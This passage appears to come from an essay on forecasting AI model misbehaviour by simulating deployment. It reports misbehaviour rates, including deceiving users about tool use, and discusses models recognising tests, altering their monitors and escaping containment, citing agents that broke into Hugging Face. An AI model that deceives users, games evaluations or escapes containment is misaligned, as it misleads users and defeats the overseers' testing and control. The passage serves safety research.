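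*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI compared predictions about its models with what the models did after release. The researchers took real conversations with an older model and had the new model rewrite the last answer without seeing the original. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. For GPT-5.4 they fixed the predictions before looking at the results from real use, and for earlier models they reconstructed the predictions afterwards.

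When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For those of these kinds that OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts also covered, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

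Overall, though, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, which better engineering might remove.

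The method works because people use each new model much as they used the last. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show it would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Going from a village to a computer is an extreme change, so conversations from the village would be a poor basis for predictions. Developers would have better evidence if programming were taught in steps. If the AI does small programming jobs after lesson 3, they can give the same jobs to the version from lesson 4 and predict how it will behave when it gets new ones. A simulation of one million conversations would still probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

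### Testing an AI that knows about computers

An AI that has learned some programming and faces the same kinds of question after every lesson may well work out that it is being tested. Discarding the copies that took the tests stops it from remembering them, but it could still recognise the next one. Its good answers would then be weaker evidence, and internal readings do not fully make up for this. Nghiem and colleagues did not test their monitor on models that adapt their behaviour to a test, and an AI that could edit its own code might also change what the monitor measures.

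The developers must also keep the AI contained while they teach it to program. Williams and colleagues faced this problem when they extended their method to coding agents. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they wanted to predict, so they had another AI simulate the results of its actions. When the simulating AI had access to a copy of the code and to records of earlier work, a model trying to tell the simulation from the real thing did no better than chance.

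A simulation of this kind contains an AI only if the AI cannot get out of the computer that runs it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also supposed to be isolated. An AI that can write only ten lines of code is unlikely to do anything similar, but each lesson makes an escape more feasible. Before each lesson, the developers need to strengthen the containment based on what they expect the AI to be able to do afterwards. They also need to treat an unexpectedly large gain in skill as a failed prediction.
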